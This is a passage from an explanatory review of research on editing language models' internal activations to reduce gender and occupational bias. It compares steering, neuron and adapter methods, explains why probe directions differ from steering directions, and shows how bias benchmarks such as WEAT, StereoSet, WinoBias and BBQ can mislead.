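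In the other test, which was small, Qwen 1.8B answered in free text what a person with a given first name does for a living in a particular industry. The name was the only clue to gender. Before the edit, the largest differences between male and female names were for "software engineer" and "product manager" in technology, and for "nurse" and "doctor" in healthcare. The edit, again with re-centring, narrowed most of the gaps among the common job titles. This is one of the few direct tests of the link between occupation and gender, but Qwen 1.8B was the smallest model in the study and is very different from current assistants.

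### Multiple-choice questions

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) compared steering with three other methods on Mistral 7B. They computed a separate vector for each of eight kinds of bias, using 300 prompt pairs from the BBQ benchmark. They chose the layer and strength using a second set of BBQ questions and tested the vectors on a third.

They also used three tests that were less similar. CLEAR-Bias contains questions designed to provoke stereotypical answers, including some with known tricks for getting round a model's safety training. StereoSet compares the probabilities of sentences, and MMLU measures general knowledge. For StereoSet they reported a combined score. When a model prefers stereotypes, this is

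$$\text{combined score} = \text{language score} \times \frac{100 - \text{stereotype score}}{50}$$

so a model with a language score of 94 and a stereotype score of 67 gets about 62. A perfect model gets 100. The table gives the results for gender, except on MMLU, where the paper reports only an average.

| Method | BBQ | CLEAR-Bias | StereoSet, combined score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 53.0 | 61.9 | 58.2 | 50.7 |
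| Anti-bias prompt | 56.3 | 76.7 | 54.8 | 34.4 |
| Self-Debias | 55.2 | 63.3 | Not applicable | 41.0 |
| Fine-tuning on BBQ | 59.5 | 63.3 | 72.6 | 27.3 |
| Steering | 67.0 | 77.6 | 62.5 | 46.8 |

In Self-Debias, the model writes several possible answers, checks each for bias and returns the first one that passes. Steering beat all three alternatives on BBQ and CLEAR-Bias, though on CLEAR-Bias it was less than 1 point ahead of a single sentence asking for fair answers. Averaged over all the kinds of bias tested, steering gained 12.8 points on BBQ, 8.3 on CLEAR-Bias and only 1 on StereoSet. For gender bias on StereoSet, steering gained 4.3 points, compared with 14.4 for fine-tuning.

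The comparison probably makes steering look better than it is. The fine-tuned model scored 27% on MMLU, where guessing would give about 25%, so this training run had badly damaged it. A gentler run might have compared better with steering. Siddique and colleagues also left out StereoSet's questions about professions, which are the most relevant to occupational bias.

Li and colleagues obtained larger gains on BBQ with FairSteer, which steers only when its detector predicts a biased answer. Accuracy rose in all six of their models, for example from 71% to 90% for Llama 3 8B and from 49% to 74% for Llama 2 13B. When they removed the detector and steered every answer, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell to 62%, lower than without any editing. Constant steering may have pushed the model away from the correct answers to BBQ questions that the text does answer.

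The BBQ gains are a poor guide to performance on new questions. Li and colleagues built the detector's dataset from as many BBQ questions as they say the benchmark contains, so the detector must have been trained on much of the test. They also used BBQ to compute the steering vector and choose the layer.

On UNQOVER, another set of questions that lack enough information to answer, the edit improved Llama 3 8B from 21% to 58%. A method that adds an anti-bias prompt based on examples of the model's own biased answers reached nearly 100%. The edit did better than this method for only two of the six models, or four when the prompts also contained a few example questions with answers.

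FairSteer had very little effect on general ability. MMLU accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points. The detector's training data included MMLU questions, so it may have learned to classify them as harmless, but accuracy also barely changed on two science tests it hadn't been trained on. This small loss of accuracy is a clear advantage over edits that change every activation.

### Preferences between sentences

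Edits that work well on multiple-choice questions have had much less effect on the probabilities a model gives to stereotypical sentences. The CrowS-Pairs score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model gives the more stereotypical sentence a higher probability, so 50 means no overall preference. FairSteer lowered the score by only 0.4 to 1.5 points, leaving every model between 66 and 71. In Llama 3 8B, it fell from 67.8 to 66.8, while accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark BBQ rose by 19 points.

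Li and colleagues also had models continue passages about different social groups, and GPT-4 rated the continuations for stereotyping on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings improved by 0.2 to 6.1 points. The test used free text but wasn't specifically about gender or occupations.

In *Acmite*, Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested DSO on three text models and found a similar lack of change. Their method, also called Acmite, trains a small set of additional weights (an adapter) and leaves the original weights fixed. A program switches the adapter on when a prompt is similar enough to one of 3,953 descriptions of gender stereotypes. Because it trains weights, Acmite is a training method rather than an activation edit, although its switch resembles FairSteer's detector.

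| Model | CrowS-Pairs, unedited | DSO | Acmite | StereoSet stereotype score, unedited | DSO | Acmite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 59.1 | 60.0 | 55.6 | 67.5 | 66.5 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 57.5 | 57.8 | 56.3 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 | 63.4 | 59.4 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 68.1 |

These results don't prove that DSO fails on text. Lan and colleagues describe it as an edit to attention heads, whereas the image experiments edited the normalisation steps, which rescale activations throughout the model, and the two versions may differ in other ways. Researchers also have less incentive to tune a competing method than their own.

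Acmite did better, but most of the preference for stereotypes remained. Its descriptions came from two datasets not used in the evaluation, so the gains are less likely to reflect practice on the test questions. Acmite had little effect on the general ability of Phi-4-mini and Qwen3, but Llama 3.1's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 84% to 81%. Leaving the adapter on all the time did more harm. Phi-4-mini's accuracy on a test of physical common sense was 69% with the adapter always on and 77% with the switch.

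Lan and colleagues also found that Qwen3 had almost no bias on BBQ's ambiguous questions before editing, but still preferred stereotypical sentences on the other two tests. A model can therefore learn to answer "not enough information" and still keep the associations that influence its writing.

### Changing individual neurons

You and colleagues tested whether switching off gender-related neurons helps a model rewrite a sentence in a feminine, masculine or gender-neutral form. The test sentences came from held-out parts of the datasets they had used to find the neurons. The baseline was the same model with the same instruction and all its neurons active.

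The effects on word counts were small. When Llama 3.1 had to write in a feminine form, switching off the masculine and neutral neurons raised feminine words as a share of all words by 0.89 percentage points and lowered the masculine share by 0.33 points. For Qwen2.5, the changes were 0.17 and 0.04 points. The two earlier neuron methods in the comparison often had larger effects, but in the wrong direction. One lowered the feminine share in Llama 3.1 by 4.37 points when the target was feminine.

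Two people also judged 200 outputs. They agreed that the edit made the model more likely to produce the requested form, with success rates rising from 85% to 99% according to one and from 87% to 94% according to the other. They disagreed about its effect on meaning. One thought the edited model always preserved the original idea, while the other thought its success rate at doing so had fallen from 93% to 86%.

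This is evidence of better control over wording but not of less bias, because the user chose the gender in every case. The experiment didn't test whether the model would call a nurse "she" when the gender was left open, and it didn't involve hiring decisions.

To reduce stereotyping, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Directional Bias Attribution*, first look for adjectives and nouns that lead a model to favour one demographic group over another. They then estimate how much each neuron contributes to the biased output and change the activations of the neurons responsible. They report less bias and little loss of performance in three widely used models. Their method targets social biases in general, so its effect on occupational bias would need a separate test.

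## Why does finding gender inside a model not show how to change its behaviour?

Most of these edits begin with a measurement. Researchers find a direction, feature or neuron that differs between two sets of texts, such as texts about women and texts about men, and then change it. But a probe can read gender from an activation even if the model doesn't use that information. The layer where gender is easiest to read may not be the best one to edit, and the direction that reads it best may not be the best one to push along. Gender information can also remain after that direction is removed. Experiments have demonstrated all four problems, although many studied properties other than gender.

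### Gender that a model stores but does not use

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested whether models give different help to people who write differently. They took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 write two versions of each. One version used wording that linguists have found to be more common among women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we". The other was more direct and used "I". The requests with hedges and "we" tended to get plainer, less formal responses.

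The researchers then added an instruction to sign off with a common male or female name. The gender of the name had no significant effect on how complex the responses were, while the effect of the wording stayed about as large as before. Yet a probe trained on the activations of Llama 3.2 3B identified the gender of the name 71.7% of the time at the best layer, where guessing would give 50%. Another probe identified the style of wording 98.8% of the time at the same layer.

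A model has to keep the name available to sign the letter, and a probe can detect gender from the name even if the model does nothing else with it. The comparison is weakened, though, because the gender signal and the lack of an effect on responses were probably found in two different models. The test of the responses appears to have used GPT-4, whose activations are not public. The experiment also measured only the style of the responses, and a name that doesn't change the style of a letter could still change a hiring decision.

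An and colleagues compared the gender readable in four models' internal representations with the models' biased behaviour. They took 7,560 biographies with the names removed, inserted each of 470 first names in turn, and asked each model for the person's occupation. For each occupation, they correlated how feminine a name is in the population with how often the model got the occupation right. They also correlated the name's position on the model's gender line with the probability of the correct occupation. If the line fully accounted for the bias, the two correlations should agree. The table gives some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

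| Occupation | Femininity of name and accuracy | Position on gender line and probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Nurse | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Journalist | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Accountant | −0.10 | −0.42 |
| Physician | −0.14 | −0.34 |
| Pastor | −0.55 | −0.65 |

Across all 28 occupations, the two columns correlated at 0.61 for this model and 0.76 for Mistral 7B, so the gender line is a useful hint. But a developer who relied on it would underestimate the bias for nurses and journalists, and would suspect a strong bias for accountants, where the name made little difference to accuracy. An and colleagues didn't edit the activations, so their results don't show that the model used the line, even for occupations where the columns agree.

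In at least one case, a model did use a gender signal that researchers could read. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen2-VL 7B, a model that takes images as well as text. The researchers gave it 20 ambiguous images for each of seven occupations and made it choose a gender. When they removed a single gender direction from the image's activations at one middle layer, the choices shifted as predicted in four of the occupations. The edit was needed to show that the model used the signal, because a probe alone could not have distinguished this case from that of the sign-off names.

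### The layer where a stereotype is readable and the layer where it acts

Many researchers choose the layer to edit by measuring where a property is easiest to read. Cyberey and colleagues, for example, picked the layer that best separated the genders. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption behind this choice in three models with 8 or 9 billion weights. It used questions in four languages about six kinds of stereotype, including gender identity.

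To find where a stereotype is readable, they wrote out each question twice, once with the factual answer and once with the stereotypical one, and trained a probe at every layer to tell the two apart. To find where it affects the model's answer, they used attribution patching, which estimates what would happen if an activation from one run of the model replaced the activation from another. Let $m$ be the score of the correct answer minus the score of its strongest rival. The estimate for layer $\ell$ is

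$$\text{Attr}(\ell) \approx \nabla_{h_\ell} m \cdot (h_\ell^{\text{clean}} - h_\ell^{\text{corrupted}})$$

The gradient $\nabla_{h_\ell} m$ measures how fast $m$ changes as each number in the activation changes. The bracket is the difference between a run that should lead to the correct answer and one that should lead to the stereotype.

The probes did best in the middle of the models, at layer 15 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, while the estimated influence peaked at the final layer in all three models. The two peaks were 53% of the model's depth apart in Llama, 48% in Gemma 2 9B and 36% in Qwen3 8B.

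Part of this distance may come from the method. The gradient is a straight-line approximation, which is more accurate near the output because fewer layers remain to add curvature. The final layer also isn't necessarily the best place to edit, because the model has almost finished its calculation by then and an edit can do little more than adjust the scores of the next words. The two peaks aren't always far apart. In the writing-style experiment, a similar test found the strongest influence in the first eight or so layers, around the layer where the style was most readable, but that test replaced everything that differed between the two versions of a request, including the words themselves.

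A developer can reasonably start with the layer where the probe performs best. But to choose between layers, the developer has to edit each one separately and test how the model then behaves.

### Features with the right label and the wrong effect

Tumurchuluun and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active for the stereotypical answer than for a control answer. The features looked promising, since 123 of the 139 with a written description matched the category of stereotype the researchers had used to find them. The gender features were about pronouns, family roles and groups such as "women" and "men".

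The researchers then switched off features one at a time and measured the change in bias on a different benchmark. With one autoencoder for Llama, 62.5% of the changes were reductions. With another autoencoder for the same model, 43.4% were reductions, and the average effect was close to zero. The largest discrepancy they report is for disability. Switching off the disability features raised the bias score by an average of 0.280 with the first Llama autoencoder and lowered it by an average of 0.090 with the Gemma autoencoder.

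A feature can be active during a stereotypical answer without promoting it. Suppose one feature makes "she" more likely after "nurse", and another is active in the same sentences but makes "he" more likely, partly cancelling the first. Both would pass the selection test, but switching off the first would reduce the stereotype, while switching off the second would strengthen it. Neither a feature's layer nor the words most closely aligned with it usefully predicted whether the bias would increase or decrease.

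These results don't rule out editing features. The researchers removed one feature at a time, so they could have missed effects that depend on several features together. They also passed each activation through the autoencoder, and errors in rebuilding it may have caused some of the changes.

### The best direction for reading and the best for steering

Even at the right layer, the direction a good probe uses may be a poor one to push activations along, because a probe is more accurate when it also uses information about anything that could interfere with its predictions.

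Suppose that an activation has a gender coordinate and an occupation coordinate. The gender coordinate is 2 points higher for women than for men, and 1 point higher for nurses than for mechanics. The occupation coordinate is 1 for nurses and 0 for mechanics. Half of the women and half of the men are nurses. Activations vary randomly around the following averages.

| Text about | Gender coordinate | Occupation coordinate | Gender minus occupation |
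|---|---|---|---|
| A woman who is a nurse | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| A woman who is a mechanic | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A man who is a nurse | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A man who is a mechanic | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gender coordinate alone is ambiguous, because a male nurse at 1 is close to a female mechanic at 2. The best linear probe subtracts the occupation coordinate, which gives 2 for women and 0 for men. The probe's direction is (1, −1), but the average difference between women and men is (2, 0), which doesn't involve occupation. Steering along the probe's direction would make a text about a nurse both more "female" and more like a text about a mechanic.

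The general rule uses $\Sigma_W$, the covariance matrix of the activations within each gender. If $\delta$ is the difference between the two means, the direction that best separates the groups is

$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\delta$$

provided that the groups have the same covariance and a bell-shaped distribution. If a share $\pi$ of the texts are about women, the covariance over all the texts is $\Sigma = \Sigma_W + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\delta^{\top}$. Multiplying this by $w$ gives the way the activations change, on average, as the probe's score rises:

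$$\Sigma w = \left(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta\right)\delta$$

The term in brackets is a number, so the result points along $\delta$. The activations differ along $\delta$, although the probe measures them along $w$.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this matters in practice. They built a range of directions between the two:

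$$w_\lambda = (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$$

scaled to length 1. When $\lambda$ is small, the direction makes the full correction for covariance. As $\lambda$ grows, the correction fades and the direction approaches the plain difference of means.

A fair comparison also has to allow for the force of each push, since any direction can win if the researcher pushes harder along it. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared the directions at an equal side effect. They took 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia and measured how much each edit changed the model's next-word probabilities from $p_0$ to $p_T$:

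$$K = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{x}\sum_v p_0(v \mid x)\log\frac{p_0(v \mid x)}{p_T(v \mid x)}$$

$K$ is zero if the edit changes nothing. For each direction, they recorded the effect at the strength that brought $K$ to the same small value.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, the best direction for steering was always closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing. For truthfulness, the best probe ranked a true answer above a false one at least 96% of the time, but steering with its direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference of means. The two directions were only partly aligned, and the researchers couldn't steer much harder to compensate without exceeding their limit on side effects.

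For sentiment, the best probe at first steered about as well as the difference of means, but the probe was trained on longer texts than the ones used for steering. When both used the same texts, a direction with a moderate correction for covariance had 22% to 54% of the effect of the difference of means. For truthfulness in Gemma, however, the same kind of direction steered 30% more strongly than the difference of means, also with matching texts. Even there, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was.

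Sadeghi and Becker didn't test gender, but the algebra applies to any property that divides texts into two groups. Occupation is an obvious source of the covariance that tilts a gender probe, since An and colleagues found that "nurse" moves names along the gender line. The effect sizes in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments depended on the concept, the model and the texts, so a developer would have to measure them again for gender. Those experiments also covered only pushes and rotations, whereas the edits that worked best in hiring moved each activation to a fixed position. LEACE avoids the problem by measuring gender along the covariance-adjusted direction and then moving the activation along the difference of means.

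A broader comparison also found that how well a method detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it steers a model. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested many methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights, using lists of 500 concepts. Difference of means was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept. But a simple prompt beat every method that edits activations at making the model write about the concept, and further training came second.

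The steering score combined how well the response included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English, and a zero on any of the three made the whole score zero. This penalised edits that forced the concept into the text at the expense of fluency or the instruction. However, the ranking of prompts above edits may not hold for bias, because it is easier to prompt a model to add a topic than to ignore a candidate's gender, and anti-bias prompts have often failed in realistic hiring tests.

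### Why the same push has different effects

A direction can work well in one sentence and fail in another. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain this by splitting the effect of a small push into three factors. Let $v$ be the push, and let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into changes in the scores of the next words. Let $r$ be a list with a 1 for every word that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other word. The change in the total probability of the concept's words is approximately

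$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\times\;\sigma_p(r)\;\times\;\text{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

where the standard deviations and the correlation give each word a weight equal to its current probability $p$.

The first factor is capacity, or how much the push changes the word scores. Later layers barely react to a push in most directions. The researchers found that the sensitivity was concentrated in roughly 20 to 50 of several thousand directions, and that these varied with the text.

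The second factor is responsiveness, which equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, where $P$ is the total probability the model already gives to the concept's words. In the GPT-2 example, "she" had a probability of 22.4% after "The nurse said that", so the factor is 0.42. In a sentence where "she" has a probability of 0.1%, the factor is 0.03. If the other two factors were equal, the same push would have about a thirteenth of the effect in that sentence.

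The third factor, alignment, is the correlation between the words whose scores rise and the words that express the concept. This correlation can be negative, and the push then suppresses the concept it was meant to promote.

Shafran and Geva tested the account on 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For each factor, they compared the top quarter of cases with the bottom quarter. Low capacity reduced the effect of a push by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it. They also computed the best direction for the same concept in different texts. In most of the models these directions had little in common, and a direction taken from another text had at most 40% of the alignment of the text's own best direction.

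The 50 concepts were general, such as expressions of trust, and the formula is accurate only for small pushes. Still, it suggests two problems for steering against occupational bias. A vector tuned on pronouns could have little effect when the next word is "yes" or "no". And if a model favours women as nurses and men as mechanics, no single push would correct the bias for both jobs. An edit that moves all candidates to the same position on the gender line avoids the second problem.

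Shafran and Geva also used these findings to train probes that could use only the directions with high capacity. These probes steered better than ordinary ones, by a median of 17% to 118% depending on the model, while their median accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. A probe that detects a concept can therefore be made better at steering, but only by using information about the model's output to choose its direction.

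### What remains after one direction is removed

The oldest evidence against the fourth conclusion comes from systems that give each word one fixed vector. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined the word vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had edited. The edit succeeded completely by the original measure, since neutral words no longer had any component along the gender line.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words most biased towards each gender before the edit and used a program to sort all 1,000 into two clusters by similarity, without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original bias of another 4,000 with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before the edit.

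Words' old gender leans could still be predicted because the edit changed one direction out of 300 and left most of the similarities between words as they were. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", and these neighbours indicated its old lean. Gonen and Goldberg also tested a second method, which trained the vectors from scratch to concentrate gender in one coordinate. After the researchers discarded that coordinate, a classifier could still predict the lean with 96.5% accuracy.

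They warned that a résumé classifier could learn to favour men from such cues even without access to gender itself. That is a real danger when someone trains a new system on the edited vectors. A finished language model can't learn a new way to find the leftover information, because its weights are fixed. But it might already have one, since it had many opportunities during training to connect "receptionist" with women by routes that don't pass through the edited direction.

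Even LEACE's guarantee wouldn't cover Gonen and Goldberg's classifier, which could draw curved boundaries. But the sign-off names show that leftover information isn't always harmful. If a probe can still detect gender after an edit, only the model's outputs can show whether the model uses what is left.

### Errors that a probe can detect but steering cannot correct

The clearest failure to control a behaviour that can be detected inside a model comes from medicine. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer each of about 10,000 medical exam questions ten times. If at least six of the ten answers to a question were right, Liu classed the long wrong ones as "overthinking", since the model could evidently find the right answer but had reasoned its way to a different one.

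A probe distinguished these errors from other errors 71.6% of the time. Always guessing the more common kind would have been right 66.7% of the time, so the signal was weak, but it was statistically reliable. Liu then tried 29 versions of steering to correct the errors on 1,273 new questions, and no version reliably improved accuracy.

In three versions that Liu examined closely, the edits changed between 38% and 56% of the answers, but they spoiled at least as many answers as they corrected. Pushing along the direction shared by all kinds of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Removing the direction for overthinking lowered it by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference on average.

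Liu's main explanation is that the direction for overthinking was entangled with reasoning the model needed, so a push along it disturbed that reasoning too. By one measure, 88% of the direction was shared with the general difference between right and wrong answers. Timing may also matter, because much of the signal appeared too late for an edit to prevent the error. The probe read the activation at the end of the finished response, and a similar probe just before the response began was right only 54.4% of the time, where chance was 50%.

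A small network that learned a different correction for each activation raised accuracy by 2.8 points, fixing 140 wrong answers but making 104 right ones wrong. So a more flexible edit may work when a fixed one fails. Liu also improved accuracy without any editing, by using another probe to decide which answers to withhold. Withholding the 40% that the probe scored as least likely to be right raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points. The equivalent in hiring would be to send some decisions to a person instead of editing the model.

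Entanglement is a plausible risk for gender too, because a model's representations of gender and occupation overlap and a hiring tool needs information about occupation. But correcting a medical error is harder, because the edit has to lead the model to the right answer among several. An edit against hiring bias only has to stop the model from using gender, which should make no difference to the decision.

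### How edits have changed hiring decisions anyway

The strongest counterargument is that Karvonen and Marks's edit reduced gender gaps in hiring decisions, even though it started from only a difference between averages. Finding how a model represents gender can therefore lead to a way of changing its behaviour.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, provide further evidence from a version of the same task. They computed an "expertise" direction from two sets of general statements unrelated to hiring, one with statements like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and the other with statements like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They then pushed three models along this direction while the models screened 111 résumés for an IT job. The table gives the percentage of candidates each model chose to hire.

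| Model | Pushed towards novice | No edit | Pushed towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8 | 49.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2 | 95.3 | 98.9 |

A direction learned from a few simple sentences can thus have a large effect on hiring. But an edit can change a decision through information that the model wasn't using to make it. Pushing Llama towards "novice" cut its hiring rate by more than half, yet Fuentes and Mueller concluded that, without the edit, Llama relied on attributes other than expertise to choose between candidates.

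The study is less informative about gender. Its abstract states that gender and race affect how the model represents a user's expertise, but the caption to its main results reports no significant differences between genders or races. The study doesn't establish that models treat women and men differently in hiring because they represent one group as more competent than the other.

Three features of Karvonen and Marks's method may explain why it succeeded. They started from the difference of means, the kind of direction that steered better than a probe in most of Sadeghi and Becker's tests. They edited every layer and every token, so they didn't need to know where the model used gender. They also moved each activation to a midpoint instead of pushing all of them by the same amount, so they didn't need to know which gender the model would favour for a given job.

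Karvonen and Marks also had a goal that made their edit more likely to work. A résumé screener can ignore gender and still do its job, so removing the information does little harm as long as the edit leaves qualifications alone. The goal is less clear when editing how a model writes. If a story needs a nurse, the model has to give the nurse a gender or avoid the question, and setting the activation to a midpoint doesn't determine which it will do. Most importantly, Karvonen and Marks judged the edit by the models' decisions on real résumés, so they could see whether it worked.

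## Do better bias scores mean fairer decisions?

Unlike Karvonen and Marks, most researchers judge their edits by standard bias scores. A better score often comes with only slightly fairer decisions. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2026), Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues trained three models to be less biased. The models' average bias score fell by 89%, but the average difference between their predictions for women and men fell by only 5%. This is partly because of how the scores work.

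### Similarity between word vectors

The word embedding association test (WEAT) measures bias in systems that give each word one fixed vector. It needs two sets of target words, $S$ and $T$, such as male-dominated and female-dominated occupations, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$, such as "he" and "man" against "she" and "woman". *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) gives the formula. For each target word $c$, it compares the average similarity to the two attribute sets:

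$$g(c) = \underset{a \in A}{\text{mean}} \cos(c, a) - \underset{b \in B}{\text{mean}} \cos(c, b)$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, so a positive $g$ means that the word is closer to the male words. The final score, called the effect size, is

$$\text{WEAT} = \frac{\text{mean}_{s \in S}\, g(s) - \text{mean}_{t \in T}\, g(t)}{\text{standard deviation of } g \text{ over } S \text{ and } T}$$

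Suppose that a developer tries two edits on a system with four occupations.

| | Before | Edit 1 | Edit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g$(engineer) | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| $g$(mechanic) | 0.06 | 0.006 | −0.34 |
| $g$(nurse) | −0.06 | −0.006 | 0.34 |
| $g$(secretary) | −0.10 | −0.010 | −0.50 |
| WEAT | 1.68 | 1.68 | 0.32 |

Edit 1 removes nine-tenths of every association, but the score stays the same because the standard deviation shrinks by the same proportion. Edit 2 makes every word more strongly gendered but improves the score, because the associations no longer follow the expected pattern.

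The choice of words also affects the score. According to *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019), WEAT's effect size is always at its maximum, in one direction or the other, when each target set contains a single word. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) reports that WEAT can confirm that a system has a stereotype but can't prove that it has none.

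### Preferences between sentences

The StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores are the percentage of pairs in which a model prefers the stereotypical sentence, so the ideal score is 50. Suppose half of the pairs are about nurses and half are about mechanics, and each pair has one sentence with "she" and one with "he". A model that always prefers "she" chooses the stereotype for every nurse and the opposite for every mechanic, so it scores 50 despite its extreme skew.

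The count also ignores the size of each preference. A model that makes the stereotypical sentence 1% more probable gets the same result for that pair as one that makes it a hundred times more probable. An edit can therefore improve the score by reversing a few slight preferences while leaving the strongest stereotypes unchanged.

A model that chooses at random also scores about 50, as BERT did after the INLP edit in Parihar and colleagues' comparison. StereoSet's combined score guards against this by including the language score. For a stereotype score $s$ on either side of 50, it is

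$$\text{combined score} = \text{language score} \times \frac{\min(s,\, 100 - s)}{50}$$

INLP lowered BERT's combined score from 64 to 49, which correctly marks the edit as a failure.

### Matching pronouns to occupations

WinoBias tests whether a system can work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" is the farmer. Most farmers are men, so the sentence is anti-stereotypical, and replacing "she" with "he" makes it stereotypical. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presents 3,160 such sentences about 40 occupations. Half of them require knowledge of the world to work out the pronoun, while grammar is enough for the other half.

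The bias score is the difference in accuracy between the two conditions:

$$\text{gap} = F_{\text{stereotypical}} - F_{\text{anti-stereotypical}}$$

where $F$ is a measure of accuracy that penalises both wrong links and missed ones. A system passes if the gap is close to zero for both kinds of sentence.

Zhao and colleagues retrained a neural system on text with swapped genders and anonymised names, gave it less biased word vectors, and tested it on the harder sentences.

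| | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 |
| After | 63.9 | 62.8 | 1.1 |

Nearly half of the improvement came from lower accuracy on stereotypical sentences. That may be unavoidable, since a system that stops relying on stereotypes no longer benefits when they happen to be right, and average accuracy stayed about the same. But a system that guessed at random would have no gap between its accuracy on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, so the score means little without both accuracies. Zhao and colleagues note that their test can show that a system is biased but not that it is unbiased.

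### Questions with and without enough information

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains 58,492 multiple-choice questions built from templates. In one template, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher. The question is either "Who is bad at math?" or "Who is good at math?", and the options are the girl, the boy and a version of "unknown". The correct answer in this ambiguous form is "unknown". A clarified form adds that one child found the class too easy and the other was afraid of failing, which makes one of the children the correct answer.

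For the clarified questions, the bias score is

$$s = 2 \times \frac{n_{\text{stereotypical}}}{n_{\text{stereotypical}} + n_{\text{anti-stereotypical}}} - 1$$

which runs from −1 to 1 and leaves out the "unknown" answers. For the ambiguous questions, the researchers compute the same quantity and multiply it by the share of wrong answers:

$$s_{\text{ambiguous}} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times s$$

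This equals the share of stereotypical answers minus the share of anti-stereotypical ones. The table shows how three models would score on 100 ambiguous questions.

| Model | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Unknown | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes guesses | 30 | 10 | 60 | 0.20 |
| Almost always answers "unknown" | 4 | 0 | 96 | 0.04 |
| Always answers "the boy" | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

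The second model has a much better score than the first, but every guess it makes follows the stereotype. The third gets a perfect bias score because "the boy" is stereotypical for one question and anti-stereotypical for the other.

A model that answered "unknown" to everything would get full marks on the ambiguous questions and fail every clarified one. The clarified bias score may not reflect this failure. If a model answers "unknown" to 90 of 100 clarified questions, and five of its other 10 answers are stereotypical, its bias score is 0 even though it was right at most 10% of the time. A developer therefore also needs to know the model's accuracy on clarified questions. The Bias-Free Score in BiasFreeBench also rewards a model for always choosing "unknown".

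Parrish and colleagues warn against treating a BBQ score near zero as proof that a model is unbiased. Each category has only 25 to 50 templates, all based on stereotypes in the English-speaking United States. BBQ is also a limited test of occupational bias because, as Lin and colleagues point out, it has no category for professions.

Some benchmark items are faulty. In 2021, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender, a pronoun test similar to WinoBias. They found many sentence pairs in which it was unclear what the stereotype was, or whether the contrast between the two sentences captured it. A model's preference in such a pair reveals little about stereotyping, so an edit that changes the preference may not have made the model any fairer.

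### The early dispute over intrinsic scores

An intrinsic score would still be useful if it reliably predicted bias in a task. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested this with WEAT in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020). They increased or decreased the bias in word vectors by removing some sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors. They then used the vectors in programs that resolved pronouns or detected hate speech, and measured how much the programs' accuracy differed between groups.

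WEAT predicted bias in pronoun resolution moderately well for one kind of word vector but not for another. For hate speech in English and Spanish, WEAT had no consistent relationship with bias, and sometimes a better score went with more bias. The researchers left out edits that remove a gender direction because they expected those to improve WEAT without changing bias in the tasks.

The mismatch could also come from comparing different biases. WEAT might measure the link between women and the arts, for example, while the task involves farmers and nurses. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words taken from the tasks themselves. The correlations with WinoBias were then moderate to high, but those with hate speech detection remained weak or absent.

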